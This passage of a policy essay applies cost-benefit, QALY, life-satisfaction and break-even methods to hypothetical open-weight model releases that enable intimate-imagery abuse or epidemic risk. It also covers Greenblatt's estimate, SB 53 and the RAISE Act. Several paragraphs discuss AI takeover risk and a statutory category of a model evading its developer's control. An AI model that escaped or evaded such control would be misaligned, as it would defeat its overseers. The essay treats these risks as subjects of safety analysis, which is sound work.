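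Estimates of the value of a statistical life come from surveys and from choices people already make, such as buying smoke detectors or taking a dangerous job for higher pay. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives the current figure as $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The department raises the figure as prices and real incomes rise.

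Money is a natural unit for small savings spread over many people. It can also reflect differences between deaths that a simple count leaves out. The EPA sees good evidence that people will pay more to avoid dying of cancer than to avoid a fatal accident, perhaps because of the long illness and the dread. People might well pay a similar premium to avoid dying in an engineered epidemic.

Measuring harms by what people would pay to avoid them gives less weight to harms to the poor, because people can only pay what they have. Viscusi and Masterman (2017), in *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, estimated an average value of $6.4 million per statistical life in high-income countries and $107,000 in low-income ones. Their estimates for individual countries range from $45,000 to $18.3 million. An analyst who used the averages to assess an epidemic would count a death in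 a low-income country as about a sixtieth of a death in a high-income one.

Using the lower figure is defensible in some decisions. *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe, 2019) explains that these values describe how much of their own income people would exchange for a lower risk to themselves. If a poor country's taxpayers are paying for cleaner water, making them buy safety at American prices would take money they might rather spend on food or school. But this reasoning doesn't apply to people who might die in an engineered epidemic, because they aren't deciding how to spend their own money and bear the risk so that others can save on software.

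For a release, then, a single value for everybody is much easier to defend, and the EPA already recommends one within the United States, whatever a person's age or income. An analyst who extends this to the whole world is overruling willingness to pay on moral grounds. That is the right decision, but the analysis should present it as a moral judgement.

The EPA also warns that totals ignore who gains and who loses. A policy passes the test if the winners could in principle compensate the losers, even if they never do. Full compensation is probably impossible, even in principle, for the victims of Release A.

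### A price for intimate imagery

The same method could in theory produce a "value of a statistical victim". Suppose again that the 2,000 victims of the unfiltered Release A could be any of 100 million people with photographs online, so each has a 1 in 50,000 chance of being a victim. If they would pay an average of $2 a year each to remove that risk, the harm comes to $200 million, or $100,000 per victim, which far exceeds the $40 million that users save. If they would pay only 20 cents, the harm comes to $20 million and the release passes. A difference of $1.80 per person changes the verdict, and it would be hard to detect in a survey about such a small risk.

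Better surveys would not fix the problems with asking people what they would pay to avoid a harm. Many of the people most at risk are teenage girls, who have little money of their own and so could offer little. And asking a woman what she would pay to stop others from using software to make fake nude images of her assumes that they have a right to do it unless she pays. An economist could instead ask how much she would have to be paid to agree to it, which is her willingness to accept. She might name an enormous sum or refuse any sum at all. People can give different answers to the two questions even for ordinary goods, but here the difference may be between a modest cost and an unlimited one.

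To choose between the questions, the economist has to know whether the person depicted has a right not to appear in such pictures. Willingness to pay can't settle that, because whether she has the right determines whether she would be selling it or buying it. Anyone who prices dignitary harm has therefore already taken a position on the limits the calculation was supposed to replace.

Liberty poses a similar problem. People would pay to run a model privately, but the amount would mostly reflect how much they expect to use it, so it would leave out the value of being allowed to run one even if they never do.

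### Counting deaths

Counting expected deaths removes the distortion caused by income, since a death in a poor country counts as much as a death in a rich one. It also makes some comparisons simple. If two versions of a language model are equally useful, but one adds 100 expected deaths a year and the other adds 40, choosing between them doesn't require putting a price on a life.

On this measure, though, all three options for Release A score zero. There would be no reason to prefer the filter, or even hosted access with a careful host, unless some of the victims died as a result of the abuse. The measure also leaves out savings. Release B would lead to 100 expected deaths a year and bring no benefit that counts, so it would fail, and so would any other release with even the smallest fatal risk.

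The obvious fix is to also count the deaths that a release prevents. If the 300 research groups that need Release B's weights developed treatments that saved 100 lives a year, the deaths prevented would equal the deaths caused. Listing only the deaths caused makes a release look worse than listing both, so for a fair comparison, assessors have to search equally hard for each. The count would still leave out the $5 billion, the private use and everyone who survives an epidemic with lasting injuries.

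### Years of health and satisfaction with life

Health economists use a finer unit, the quality-adjusted life year or QALY. A year in full health counts as one, death counts as zero, and a year of illness counts as something in between. Researchers usually set the value for an illness by asking people how much of their lifetime they would give up to be well. This lets economists count injuries and depression as well as deaths.

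Suppose that being a victim of intimate imagery lowers a person's health by a tenth for two years, so each victim loses 0.2 of a healthy year. Release A's filter, which had no value on a count of deaths, then saves 280 healthy years by sparing 1,400 people. It costs users $4 million, or about $14,000 per healthy year, which is well within what health services in rich countries commonly pay.

Two well-known problems with the unit are that it favours saving the young over the old, because the young have more years to lose, and that saving a disabled person can count for less, because their years carry a lower weight. For intimate imagery, the bigger problem is that the unit counts a violation only by its effect on health. A victim who still sleeps well and goes to work has lost no health, even though someone made and shared a sexual picture of her against her will.

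A broader measure asks people how satisfied they are with their lives on a scale from 0 to 10. Some economists call one point for one person for one year a WELLBY. If each victim loses two points for two years, the filter's benefit is 5,600 points. The filter costs each of the 200,000 users $20 in lost savings. If they earn $40,000 a year, and a 1% rise in income adds 0.005 points of satisfaction, those lost savings total 50 points. These inputs are assumptions, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of more than 100 to change the result.

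Unlike dollars, life satisfaction allows for the difference between poor and rich users. It can also count the fear of people who are never depicted. If a million girls each lost a hundredth of a point from worrying about fakes, the total would be 10,000 points, more than the filter gains by sparing actual victims. Survey researchers would struggle to measure such a small change in each girl, so it would probably go unrecorded.

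Measuring well-being fails more seriously when the victim never finds out. If a man makes sexual pictures of a colleague and shares them in a private group, and she never hears of it, her health and her answers on a satisfaction survey stay the same, so the harm counts as zero. The measure would even count against telling her, because learning the truth would lower her well-being, and a site that hid the abuse from its victims would appear to have reduced the harm. The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that discovering a betrayal makes us unhappy because being betrayed is already bad.

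Some philosophers hold that well-being consists partly in getting what one wants, or in having goods such as respect, whether or not one feels the difference. On those views, the woman in the pictures is worse off even though she doesn't know it. That seems a better account of her situation, but no questionnaire can measure the loss, so an assessor who accepts this account has to count the wrong separately.

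### Greenblatt's estimate

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) tried to weigh the harms and benefits of open models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He estimates the harm at about 100,000 expected deaths a year, compared with a world in which nobody publishes such models and the closed ones have good safeguards. This figure covers the whole class of models, so a developer deciding whether to add one more to those in circulation can't use it as the marginal risk.

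Most of the deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which Greenblatt says killed around 30 million people. Open weights would raise that chance by "somewhat more than 0.1% per year". But 0.1% of 30 million is only 30,000. To reach 100,000 deaths, the added chance would have to be about 0.33%, or the average pandemic would have to kill many more people than COVID-19 did.

The numbers can be reconciled if, for example, nine in ten such pandemics would kill 30 million people and the tenth would kill 400 million. The average is then 67 million deaths, and an added chance of 0.15% gives about 100,000 expected deaths. Greenblatt says that pandemic deaths are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few extreme events account for much of the total, and that early attacks might inspire imitators. But the post doesn't show how these parts combine, and the total depends heavily on events much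 worse than its example. Greenblatt calls the estimate quite uncertain, mainly because it depends on how many bioterrorists have at least some competence.

A reader commenting on the post used the average death rate in epidemics between 1900 and 2023 to calculate that about 2.4 million people a year should be expected to die in epidemics anyway. The extra 100,000 would be an increase of about 4%.

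Greenblatt prices each death at between $1 million and $10 million, including the wider economic damage of a pandemic. At 100,000 deaths a year, the annual harm is between $100 billion and $1 trillion. At 30,000, it would be between $30 billion and $300 billion. Greenblatt doubts that the ordinary benefits of open weights reach $100 billion, since they would have to raise GDP by 0.1% to 1% more than the same models would if they stayed closed.

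GovAI's estimate for lone attackers also came to about $100 billion, but it was based on 12,000 deaths rather than Greenblatt's 100,000. Someone who saw only the dollar totals would think the two estimates agreed.

Open weights do more harm than good by this measure, but Greenblatt thinks they are probably beneficial overall because they could reduce a different danger, that of AI systems escaping human control and taking power. Researchers outside the AI companies could use open weights to study a model's internals and retrain it as they liked, which would help them make later systems safer. The public would also see more clearly what AI can do. Greenblatt puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30% and, averaging over possible futures, expects perhaps 20% of people to die from a takeover or other causes.

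A fifth of humanity is about 1.6 billion people. If open weights lowered that expected toll by one part in 16,000, they would save 100,000 lives, enough to offset a year of additional pandemic deaths. This is how a vague benefit can outweigh a very large harm. But the effect is far too small to observe, and even its direction is uncertain. Greenblatt acknowledges that open weights could also help outside researchers build more powerful AI, which would probably make things worse. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control off their list of risks that openness increases, because they found no substantial evidence that openness increases it. That makes Greenblatt's worry less pressing, but it isn't evidence that openness reduces the risk.

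Greenblatt concludes that the benefits of release probably outweigh the harms, but declines to campaign for it. One reason is that release means "paying a large tax in blood" for an uncertain reduction in a future risk, and another is that campaigning for other things would achieve more. Greenblatt also advises people who worry mainly about takeover not to campaign against these releases, because they would be opposing a popular cause to prevent something that is probably good by their own standards. Greenblatt says they should still hold companies to their existing safety promises and object if a company misleads the public about the dangers.

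If expected deaths were all that mattered, it would be odd to think that a policy probably saves lives overall and still refuse to endorse it. Greenblatt's reasons are partly practical, since a person has limited time for campaigning. But Greenblatt also thinks a company would be acting aggressively if it published such a model without a decision from an impartial and legitimate body. That condition doesn't come from counting deaths, so Greenblatt, too, seems to be using more than one measure.

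The conclusion is also conditional. Better access to closed models for safety researchers would shrink the benefit of openness. Release would probably do more harm than good once models could speed up progress in AI methods by about 1.5 times, or could copy themselves and survive without human help. Greenblatt wrote soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, so applying his conclusion to the models of late 2026 requires checking those conditions again. The recommended precautions depend less on those conditions. Filtering virology out of the training data might cut the risk to a half or a third, and screening orders for synthetic DNA could remove most of the risk at that level of capability.

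### Release B in each unit

Release B is much less dangerous than the models Greenblatt had in mind. It adds 100 expected deaths a year, which cost $1 billion at $10 million each, while its users save $5 billion. With the Department of Transportation's figure, the deaths cost $1.42 billion. If the epidemic would also do $5 trillion in economic damage, a 1 in 10,000 chance of it adds another $500 million. The savings are still well above the total cost. Leaving the economic damage aside, they would exceed the cost of the deaths at any value below $50 million per death.

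The $1 billion figure assumes that the world's eight billion people would pay an average of 12.5 cents a year each to remove an added 1 in 80 million chance of dying. Nobody has checked whether they would. Economists infer the price from people who buy smoke detectors or take dangerous jobs, but those people are responding to much larger risks. Applying that price here assumes that willingness to pay shrinks in exact proportion to the risk. It also assumes that a tiny chance of a million deaths is no worse than a hundred separate deaths, which many people dispute.

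The table compares these results with those for the filter in Release A. Its figures are based on the assumptions about victims and incomes given above, and on the assumption that each person killed by the epidemic would have lived another 30 healthy years with a life satisfaction of 7 out of 10.

| Unit | Gain from filtering Release A | Cost of the filter to users | Expected yearly harm from Release B | Yearly savings from Release B |
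|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars | Depends on an unknown price per victim | $4 million | $1 billion | $5 billion |
| Deaths | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Healthy years | 280 | 0 | 3,000 | 0 |
| Points of life satisfaction for a year | 5,600 | 50 | 21,000 | 62,500 |

Release B passes by five to one in dollars and by three to one in life satisfaction, but it fails in deaths and in healthy years. The life-satisfaction result depends on how much the users earn. If B's 50 million users earned $400,000 a year instead of $40,000, their savings would be worth only 6,250 points and B would fail, though the dollar figures would stay the same. None of the four rows includes the work of the 300 research groups or the freedom to modify the model.

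### Thresholds as hidden measures

A rule that applies only above a certain level of harm also contains a measure, because somebody had to decide what to count. One example is California's SB 53, which requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish their safety plans. The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines "catastrophic risk" as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or deployment of one, will materially contribute to a disaster that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss.

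The harm must also arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now has an almost identical definition, with the same figures of more than 50 people and more than $1 billion. The original version set the first figure at 100 people and used the definition to forbid large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", according to *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a summary by the law firm Hunton. The amended version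 relies instead on published safety plans and incident reports. The governor signed it on 27 March 2026, and it becomes enforceable on 1 January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026).

California's legislators probably didn't mean to double the value of a life when they revised the thresholds in SB 53. Dividing the law's $1 billion by its 50 people gives $20 million per person. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, an earlier draft set the bar at more than 100 people alongside the same $1 billion, and the same division gives $10 million. The official American value of a statistical life lies between the two.

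The statutes almost certainly don't set an exchange rate between kinds of harm, because they list their thresholds as alternatives. An airline that charges extra for a bag over 23 kilograms or over 158 centimetres is setting separate limits on weight and size, not treating a kilogram as worth seven centimetres. Similarly, the statutes treat each kind of disaster as serious enough to require a safety plan, but not as equally bad. They count a serious injury the same as a death, and a disaster that kills 51 people the same as one that kills a million.

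The law doesn't add the two kinds of harm together either. An incident that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property would meet neither condition. At $20 million per death, the ratio of the two thresholds, the harm would total $1.7 billion, so legislators would have had to cover such an incident if they had meant the ratio as an exchange rate. The ratio is still a useful hint about whether the thresholds are reasonable, since a law that set them at 50 deaths or $50,000 would clearly have been wrong.

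The definitions exclude the harm to the 2,000 people wronged by Release A, because it comes from thousands of separate acts rather than a single incident and because intimate imagery isn't among the listed kinds of conduct. Release B's epidemic would count if the model was trained with more than 10^26 calculations, the threshold for both laws. But neither statute specifies whether a 1 in 10,000 chance is "material", and neither lets a developer subtract $5 billion in savings from the harm.

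Both laws also exclude information that people can already get in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't rely on this exclusion by pointing out that an earlier open model gives the same help. The NTIA's description of marginal risk does take earlier models into account, so a release could add very little risk by that standard and still pose a catastrophic risk under these laws.

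The NTIA's report on open weights shows how a technical definition can contain a measure that is easy to miss. The report concerned "dual-use foundation models", with a threshold of 10 billion parameters (individual weights). In the chapter *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the agency observed that people make sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults with open models well below that size. It cited Stable Diffusion 3, a family of image models with between 800 million and 8 billion parameters. A model's size roughly indicates whether it could help with a weapon, but it is a poor guide to whether the model can undress someone in a photograph. To its credit, the NTIA raised this problem when it warned that badly scoped restrictions may miss important risks.

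Companies' own rules follow the same pattern. Most of leading developers' published safety frameworks concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and AI acting on its own, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and only a minority cover other harms such as child sexual exploitation. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues wrote a framework for Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and the developer Z.AI. Its "red lines", or unacceptable outcomes, come from an earlier framework and concern cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, mass manipulation and loss of control. They don't include intimate imagery, although the text mentions deepfakes as one result of unlabelled AI content.

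The framework sorts models into three zones. A green model can be released with fully open weights if the risk remains acceptable even after someone removes its safeguards. A yellow model needs restricted or gradual release, as when Z.AI let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights. If a model crosses a red line, the developer suspends the release, however useful the model is. Benefits can still influence the decision in the yellow zone, but a red line works more like one of the limits discussed earlier.

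Developers assign a model to a zone by judging, without a numerical threshold, whether its abilities, the people who might misuse it and the settings in which it will run create more danger than society can absorb. The same model might therefore be acceptable in a country that screens orders for synthetic DNA and unacceptable in one that doesn't. Separate judgments for each country make sense for a product sold country by country, but not for open weights, because anyone can download them and an epidemic that starts where screening is weakest will spread. For this kind of risk, the sensible standard is whether the model would be acceptable in the least protected place an attacker could use.

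Leaving out intimate imagery doesn't by itself make any of these thresholds wrong, since other laws deal with it and a rule about epidemics needn't cover every harm. But staying below a catastrophe threshold shows only that a model is unlikely to cause one kind of harm, so it is a mistake to treat the model as safe in general.

### Why state a trade-off at all?

Converting harms and benefits to a single measure can distort them, but a decision-maker who refuses to convert them still has to decide. Suppose a company withholds Release B because of its 100 expected deaths, giving up $5 billion in savings for users. It then publishes another language model that also adds 100 expected deaths but saves users only $500 million. If it had done the reverse, the expected deaths would have been the same and users would have been $4.5 billion better off. The company may have had a reason, such as a difference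 in who bears the risk. But unless somebody writes down what each decision gave up and for what, nobody will notice that the choice needs explaining.

The US EPA tested this argument in practice in January 2026, when it stopped putting a money value on the deaths and illnesses that its clean air rules prevent by cutting fine particles and ozone, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026). The agency argued that the dollar figures had conveyed more certainty than was justified. Arnold & Porter's *Cost Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act Rulemaking* (2026) reports that the agency would still state how much pollution each rule removed while it looked for other methods.

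Newsday reported that W. Kip Viscusi, the economist who helped develop the government's method of pricing health risks more than four decades ago, called this an "unprecedented" use of a zero value for lives saved. Officials can still read the pollution figures and give them weight, so leaving a benefit unpriced isn't strictly the same as valuing it at zero. But the costs to industry stay in dollars, and a reader who sees a precise cost beside an unpriced benefit is likely to give the benefit too little weight. The EPA was right that a single figure can look more certain than it is. A range of figures would have addressed that complaint and kept the deaths in the calculation.

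The same danger exists for open weights. An assessment of Release A that lists $40 million in savings but marks dignity as "not quantified" will mislead many readers. It would be better to give the number of victims the same prominence as the savings.

Publishing values also lets critics challenge them. In 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates household goods, began to count the death of anyone under 18 as twice the death of an adult, or up to about $26 million. It withdrew the policy on 24 February 2026 and returned to one value for all ages, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*. The notice in the Federal Register (2026) quotes Viscusi, who told the commission in 2023 that there was "no sound rationale" for its approach. If officials had given children extra weight without publishing it, outsiders could not have objected to the policy or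 defended it.

This is a good argument for being explicit, but a weaker one for using a single unit. A choice shows how someone ranked two options, but the ranking may rest on a right or a promise rather than a price. Being consistent isn't enough either, since a company that valued every victim of intimate imagery at $100 would treat all of them badly. To be open to criticism, a developer only has to say what it gave up and what it got. If it publishes the filtered weights, it can say that it gave up $4 million of its users' savings to spare 1,400 people, and anyone can compare that with its next decision without putting a dollar value on a person's dignity.

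## Using break-even analysis where dignity has no price

A developer that has openly stated what it gave up and what it gained still has to argue that it made the right choice. Officials who write rules on safety or civil rights often have to make the same kind of argument, weighing costs in dollars against a benefit, such as dignity, that has no price. They usually use break-even analysis, in which they work out how large the benefit would have to be to justify the cost and then ask whether it is likely to be that large.

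### Three meanings of "can't be quantified"

*The Limits of Quantification* (Sunstein, 2014) distinguishes three things people may mean when they object that a harm can't be quantified. Cass Sunstein is a legal scholar who, from 2009 to 2012, ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations.

People who say dignity has no price may mean that the facts are missing. Nobody knows how many people the users of a new image editor will digitally undress, or what the victims would pay to prevent it. They may mean instead that willingness to pay is the wrong measure, even if someone could supply the figure. Suppose people in wheelchairs would each pay $200 a year to use public toilets without help. Hardly anyone would conclude that the government should provide the access and charge them for it, and the $200 may be a poor guide to how much the access improves their lives. Or they may mean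 that dignity and money are different kinds of good, so that no sum is equivalent to a humiliation.

Only the last of these is incommensurability. Research can supply missing facts, and a better measure can replace a bad one, but neither makes a humiliation the same kind of thing as a saving. In arguments about open weights, people sometimes call dignity unmeasurable when the problem is that nobody has counted the victims.

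Sunstein accepts that goods differ in kind but still thinks officials should value them in dollars where they can. People spend specific amounts of money on their children, their safety and their own dignity without believing that these are interchangeable, and a government that protects privacy does the same.

### How the method works

*Virtue Analysis* (Marisam, 2014) gives the example of a rule that costs $200 million, has priced benefits of $150 million, and also protects people's dignity. The rule breaks even if that protection is worth $50 million. The agency only has to argue that the protection is worth more or less than that, without giving an exact value, and critics can attack the argument if the agency exaggerates.

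The arithmetic is easy, but judging whether the true value is above or below the break-even point is hard. Sunstein suggests three aids. The best is an upper or lower bound on the value. A property company that needs $800 a month from each flat, and knows that worse flats nearby rent for $900, can go ahead without knowing what its own will rent for. Where there is no bound, officials can compare the case with harms that already have an official price. For example, the value of a statistical life may serve as a ceiling for harms less serious than death. If there is no good comparison either, officials can state the conditions under which the benefits would justify the costs, and list the facts they would still need to find out. Sunstein calls this conditional justification, and it may not settle the decision.

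Dividing the total cost into smaller parts often helps too. Sunstein imagines a $200 million rule to clean up lakes and rivers. Modestly improving 20 small ones would cost $10 million each, which is hard to defend, but substantially improving 200,000 would cost $1,000 each.

Sunstein concedes that some rights, such as the right not to be tortured, may not belong in any calculation of this kind. Break-even analysis helps weigh harms against benefits, so it cannot justify a release that has already failed a test for limits.

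### Cameras, prisons and toilets

In 2014 the US Department of Transportation required rear-view cameras in new cars, to stop drivers from reversing over people. It expected the rule to cost $546 million to $620 million and to bring priced benefits of only $265 million to $396 million. Its highest estimates were $924 million for the costs and $595 million for the benefits. To justify the rule, the department pointed to effects it had not priced. Many victims are very young children, and the driver is sometimes the child's own parent, whose lifelong anguish is not included in the value of a statistical life. Another unpriced benefit is that cameras make parking easier.

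The department never formally worked out how much these effects had to be worth. On its main estimates, the shortfall is between $150 million and $355 million. If Americans buy about 12 million new cars a year, the figure Sunstein uses in another example, the unpriced effects had to be worth roughly $13 to $30 per car. That seems modest for easier parking and the parents' anguish together, given that the equipment costs $44 to $142 per car, according to Claims Journal's *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of Making Safer Cars* (2014). In *Valuing the Rear-view Camera Rule*, Rowell (2012) had concluded that the agency's analysis of the proposed rule couldn't support its claim that the benefits justified the costs. That criticism was fair, but the rule may still have been worthwhile.

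The Justice Department carried out a break-even analysis for its 2012 rules on preventing rape in prisons. Its *Prison Rape Elimination Act Regulatory Impact Assessment* (2012) priced the harm in two ways, one based on willingness to pay and the other on victim compensation, but officials did not know how many people the rules would protect. The department put the cost of full compliance at $468.5 million a year. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reports that the rules would break even if they reduced the number of victims by about 1,671 a year, which is a cost of about $280,000 per victim. Sunstein puts the number of prison rapes at 160,000 or more a year, so the rules had to prevent only about 1% of them.

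Farber (2014), in *Breaking Bad?*, a reply to Sunstein, doubts both the prices and how officials used the result. The department valued preventing a forcible rape at $310,000 or $480,000. That implies that a person would accept an extra 1 in 100 chance of rape each year for a pay rise of about $4,000, and Farber sees no reason to believe it. Several commenters on the draft rules asked for stricter ones because the draft had passed the break-even test so easily. The department refused, on grounds Farber finds dubious. Break-even analysis made the refusal easier by framing the decision as yes or no, when officials should have looked for the version that did the most good.

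The Justice Department estimated how often people would benefit from its rules on toilets for wheelchair users, but didn't know what each benefit was worth. Requiring more space in single-user toilet rooms with doors that open outwards would cost $32.6 million a year more than the benefits it had priced. Disabled people would use these rooms about 677 million times a year, so the requirement would break even if safety, independence and the avoidance of stigma and humiliation were together worth just under 5 cents per use. For rooms with doors that open inwards, the shortfall was $19.14 million a year over 8.7 million uses, so those benefits would have to be worth about $2.20 per use.

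Almost everyone would agree that avoiding a humiliation is worth 5 cents, and most would probably say the same of $2.20. But a small enough unit makes any cost look trivial, so a reader should also see the total, which was $454 million for the outward-opening doors. The figures are more useful for comparing the two requirements, since each dollar prevents over 40 times as many humiliations where doors open outwards.

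### The British assessment that priced only the costs

In November 2023 the British government assessed a plan to create new offences of taking intimate images without consent and installing equipment to take them. The Ministry of Justice's *Criminal Justice Bill* (2023) gives the plan a net value of minus £81.9 million over ten years, with a range of minus £66.8 million to minus £103.2 million. The offences look like a loss to society because the ministry priced the police time, courts, legal aid and prison places they would require but, as it openly states, none of their benefits.

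The ministry did list the benefits in words. If the law deterred offenders, people would avoid emotional distress and damage to their physical health. Victims would have better protection, including anonymity in court. Some offenders would have to register with the police, which would make them easier to manage, and confidence in the criminal justice system should rise. The list has no separate entry for the wrong done to a woman who is secretly filmed and never finds out.

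The ministry asked readers to give unpriced effects "due weight", but its list doesn't show how large they would have to be for the offences to break even. The £81.9 million comes to just under £10 million a year when spread over ten years at the ministry's discount rate of 3.5%. If the offences deterred 1,000 cases a year, preventing each one would have to be worth just under £10,000 for them to break even, or just under £100,000 if they deterred only 100. The ministry predicted that the police would record 3,950 to 4,900 more cases a year, but it didn't estimate how many cases the offences would deter. That estimate is part of what is missing, and research might supply it.

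The assessment covers taking images, not sharing them or making synthetic ones, so its figures don't apply to Release A.

### Break-even figures for Releases A and B

Compared with no release, the unfiltered open weights of Release A save users $40 million and lead to 2,000 victims each year. The release breaks even at $20,000 per victim. If preventing the wrong to each victim is worth more than that, the savings alone do not justify the release.

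The $20,000 is the amount users save for each person wronged, not the price of a victim. It is an average, so it doesn't show how much worse some victims fare than others. If there are 4,000 victims rather than the forecast 2,000, the figure falls to $10,000.

The savings also leave out the freedom to run and modify the model. If that freedom were worth $10 million a year, releasing the weights would break even at $25,000 per victim. Marisam discusses cases with unpriced values on both sides and considers a presumption that they cancel out. That would be a bad rule for Release A, because we have no reason to think the wrongs to 2,000 people equal the freedom of 200,000 users. It is better to report $20,000 as the figure for savings alone, then explain how much the freedom would have to be worth to change the conclusion.

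A lower bound on the harm could help here. Suppose the release saves $20,000 per victim, and the average victim loses $5,000 to counselling, missed work and efforts to remove the pictures. If savings are the only benefit counted, the release fails when the dignitary harm is worth more than $15,000 per victim. If the losses were $25,000, they would exceed the savings whatever value anyone put on dignity.

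Comparisons with other harms are less helpful. The Justice Department's prices for sexual abuse in prison ran from $600 for some kinds of touching by staff to $480,000 for rape, and $20,000 falls well inside that range. At $10 million per statistical life, $20,000 also corresponds to a 1 in 500 chance of dying, and a woman could ask herself whether she would rather face that risk or the harm. Farber distrusts such comparisons because the value of a statistical life reflects the extra pay that workers want for dangerous jobs, while a society may protect dignity out of fairness. Setting one against the other is like comparing "the weight of an apple with the color of an orange". The question may still help someone think, but it can't serve as evidence of what the harm is worth.

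For Release B, the unknown is the probability. At $10 million per death, an event that kills one million people costs $10 trillion, so the expected cost equals the $5 billion in savings when the yearly chance of the event is 1 in 2,000. The stipulated chance of 1 in 10,000 is a fifth of that. Even if the stipulated figure is too low, B passes this test as long as the true chance is less than five times as high.

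The margin would be less reassuring for a real model. A chance of 1 in 2,000 is a sixth of the median forecast for all human causes combined in Parry and colleagues' survey, which seems a lot for one model to add. But a quarter of the forecasters put that total at 1% or more, and by their estimates the model would add a twentieth of the total or less.

The break-even chance also depends on how many people the event would kill. Farber's main worry about the method is that officials will consider the most likely outcome and ignore an unlikely one that is far worse. Suppose the epidemic has a 95% chance of killing one million people and a 5% chance of killing 100 million. The average is then almost six million deaths, and the break-even chance falls to about 1 in 12,000. Release B fails because its stipulated chance of 1 in 10,000 is higher than that, though it would have passed if officials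 had considered only the most likely death toll.

Both break-even figures compare a release with no release, so Farber's complaint about yes-or-no framing applies to them too. Even if the unfiltered weights passed the break-even test at $20,000, the developer would still have to compare them with the filtered weights.

### Describing dignity and leaving it unpriced

Bayefsky, in *Dignity as a value in agency cost-benefit analysis*, argues that agencies should put a rule's costs in dollars, describe its effects on dignity in words, and then decide. One practical reason is that the Justice Department's 5 cents covered safety and independence as well as avoiding humiliation. Even if disabled people would pay more than that, nobody could tell how much of the payment was for dignity.

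A price is the wrong kind of value for dignity, no matter how high it is. Bayefsky calls this problem mismeasurement. A parent who is insulted to hear that her child is worth at most $8 million would not feel better if the figure were $80 million.

Bayefsky distinguishes accepting a cost to protect dignity from putting a price on dignity. An obvious objection is that an agency which accepts a cost of $50 million has thereby priced the protection at $50 million or more. Bayefsky answers that money can replace a car sold at its market price, but when a government decides that protecting people's dignity would cost too much, those people lose something for which the money saved is no equivalent. Bayefsky calls this a moral remainder, and thinks that leaving dignity unpriced allows officials to acknowledge it.

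This doesn't change the decision, since the officials spend the same amount either way, but it can affect what happens afterwards. Suppose the developer of Release A publishes the filtered weights. If it believes the users' savings have fully made up for the wrongs to 600 people, it has no further reason to think about those people. But if it accepts that there is a moral remainder, it has a reason to help them get the pictures removed and to keep looking for a safer design.

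Rowell, whom Bayefsky discusses, fears that officials who refuse to price a child's life treat it as though people would spend nothing to save it. Rowell would use what people are willing to pay as an admittedly partial value. Bayefsky replies that refusing to think of a good in dollars is different from refusing to spend dollars on it. Bayefsky is right, but a total can still omit a good that nobody has priced, as in the British assessment, which left an entry empty and reported a total of minus £81.9 million.

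The description should be specific enough that readers give it weight alongside the numbers. For Release A, the developer might write that about 2,000 people a year, most of them women and girls, would have sexual pictures made of them against their will, that some would never learn of it, and that the others could never be sure every copy was gone. Readers can check and dispute each part of that, which they can't do with the word "dignity" alone. The description won't determine the answer. The developer can also print the $20,000 beside it without contradicting Bayefsky, provided it explains that this is the money at stake per victim.

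### Making a guess, or dressing up a hunch

Some critics think officials give up on numbers too easily. Masur and Posner (2016), in *Unquantified Benefits and the Problem of Regulation Under Uncertainty*, examined all 106 major rules that US agencies issued from 2010 to 2013. The agencies had fully quantified the costs and benefits of only two. For 56, they gave no figure for the costs, the benefits or both.

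Leaving benefits unpriced can have serious consequences. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down a rule limiting mercury from power plants, which cost $9.6 billion and had only about $5 million in priced benefits from reducing mercury. The EPA had described other harms from mercury at length, including memory loss and heart damage, but had not priced them. The Court ruled against the agency for failing to consider costs before deciding to regulate, but Masur and Posner think that not pricing the benefits of reducing these harms was fatal to the rule.

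Masur and Posner want officials to make a reasonable guess at the value of unpriced benefits, publish it, and revise it as evidence comes in. A guess is better than the zero that some scholars have entered, because these benefits are rarely worth nothing. Masur and Posner also say they do not understand what it could mean to weigh costs and benefits without quantifying them.

This is good advice for estimating the number of victims. The developer of Release A could predict 2,000 victims, compare the prediction with police reports and requests to remove pictures, and improve its forecast for the next model, although it couldn't recall the weights it had already published. Revising a guess about the value of dignity is much harder, because it is hard to imagine what later evidence would show that $20,000 was wrong.

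We would learn almost nothing about the risk from Release B if ten years passed without the event, because that would be 99.9% likely if the yearly chance were 1 in 10,000 and still 99.5% likely if it were 1 in 2,000. The evidence would have to come from laboratory trials and new tests of the models.

In his blog post *Dignity as a Value in Cost-Benefit Analysis by Rachel Bayefsky*, Posner suspects that officials can price dignity at least sometimes, and he worries about how far unpriced appeals to it could extend. The EPA once suggested that a pollution rule would spare people a slow death with "loss of dignity and personal control". A regulator could say something similar about car crashes, and little would then remain of the cost-benefit analysis. Marisam shares this concern and suggests that the White House could build a list of acceptable values case by case. Assessors of open models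 can guard against overly broad appeals to dignity by defining dignitary harm narrowly before they look at a particular release.

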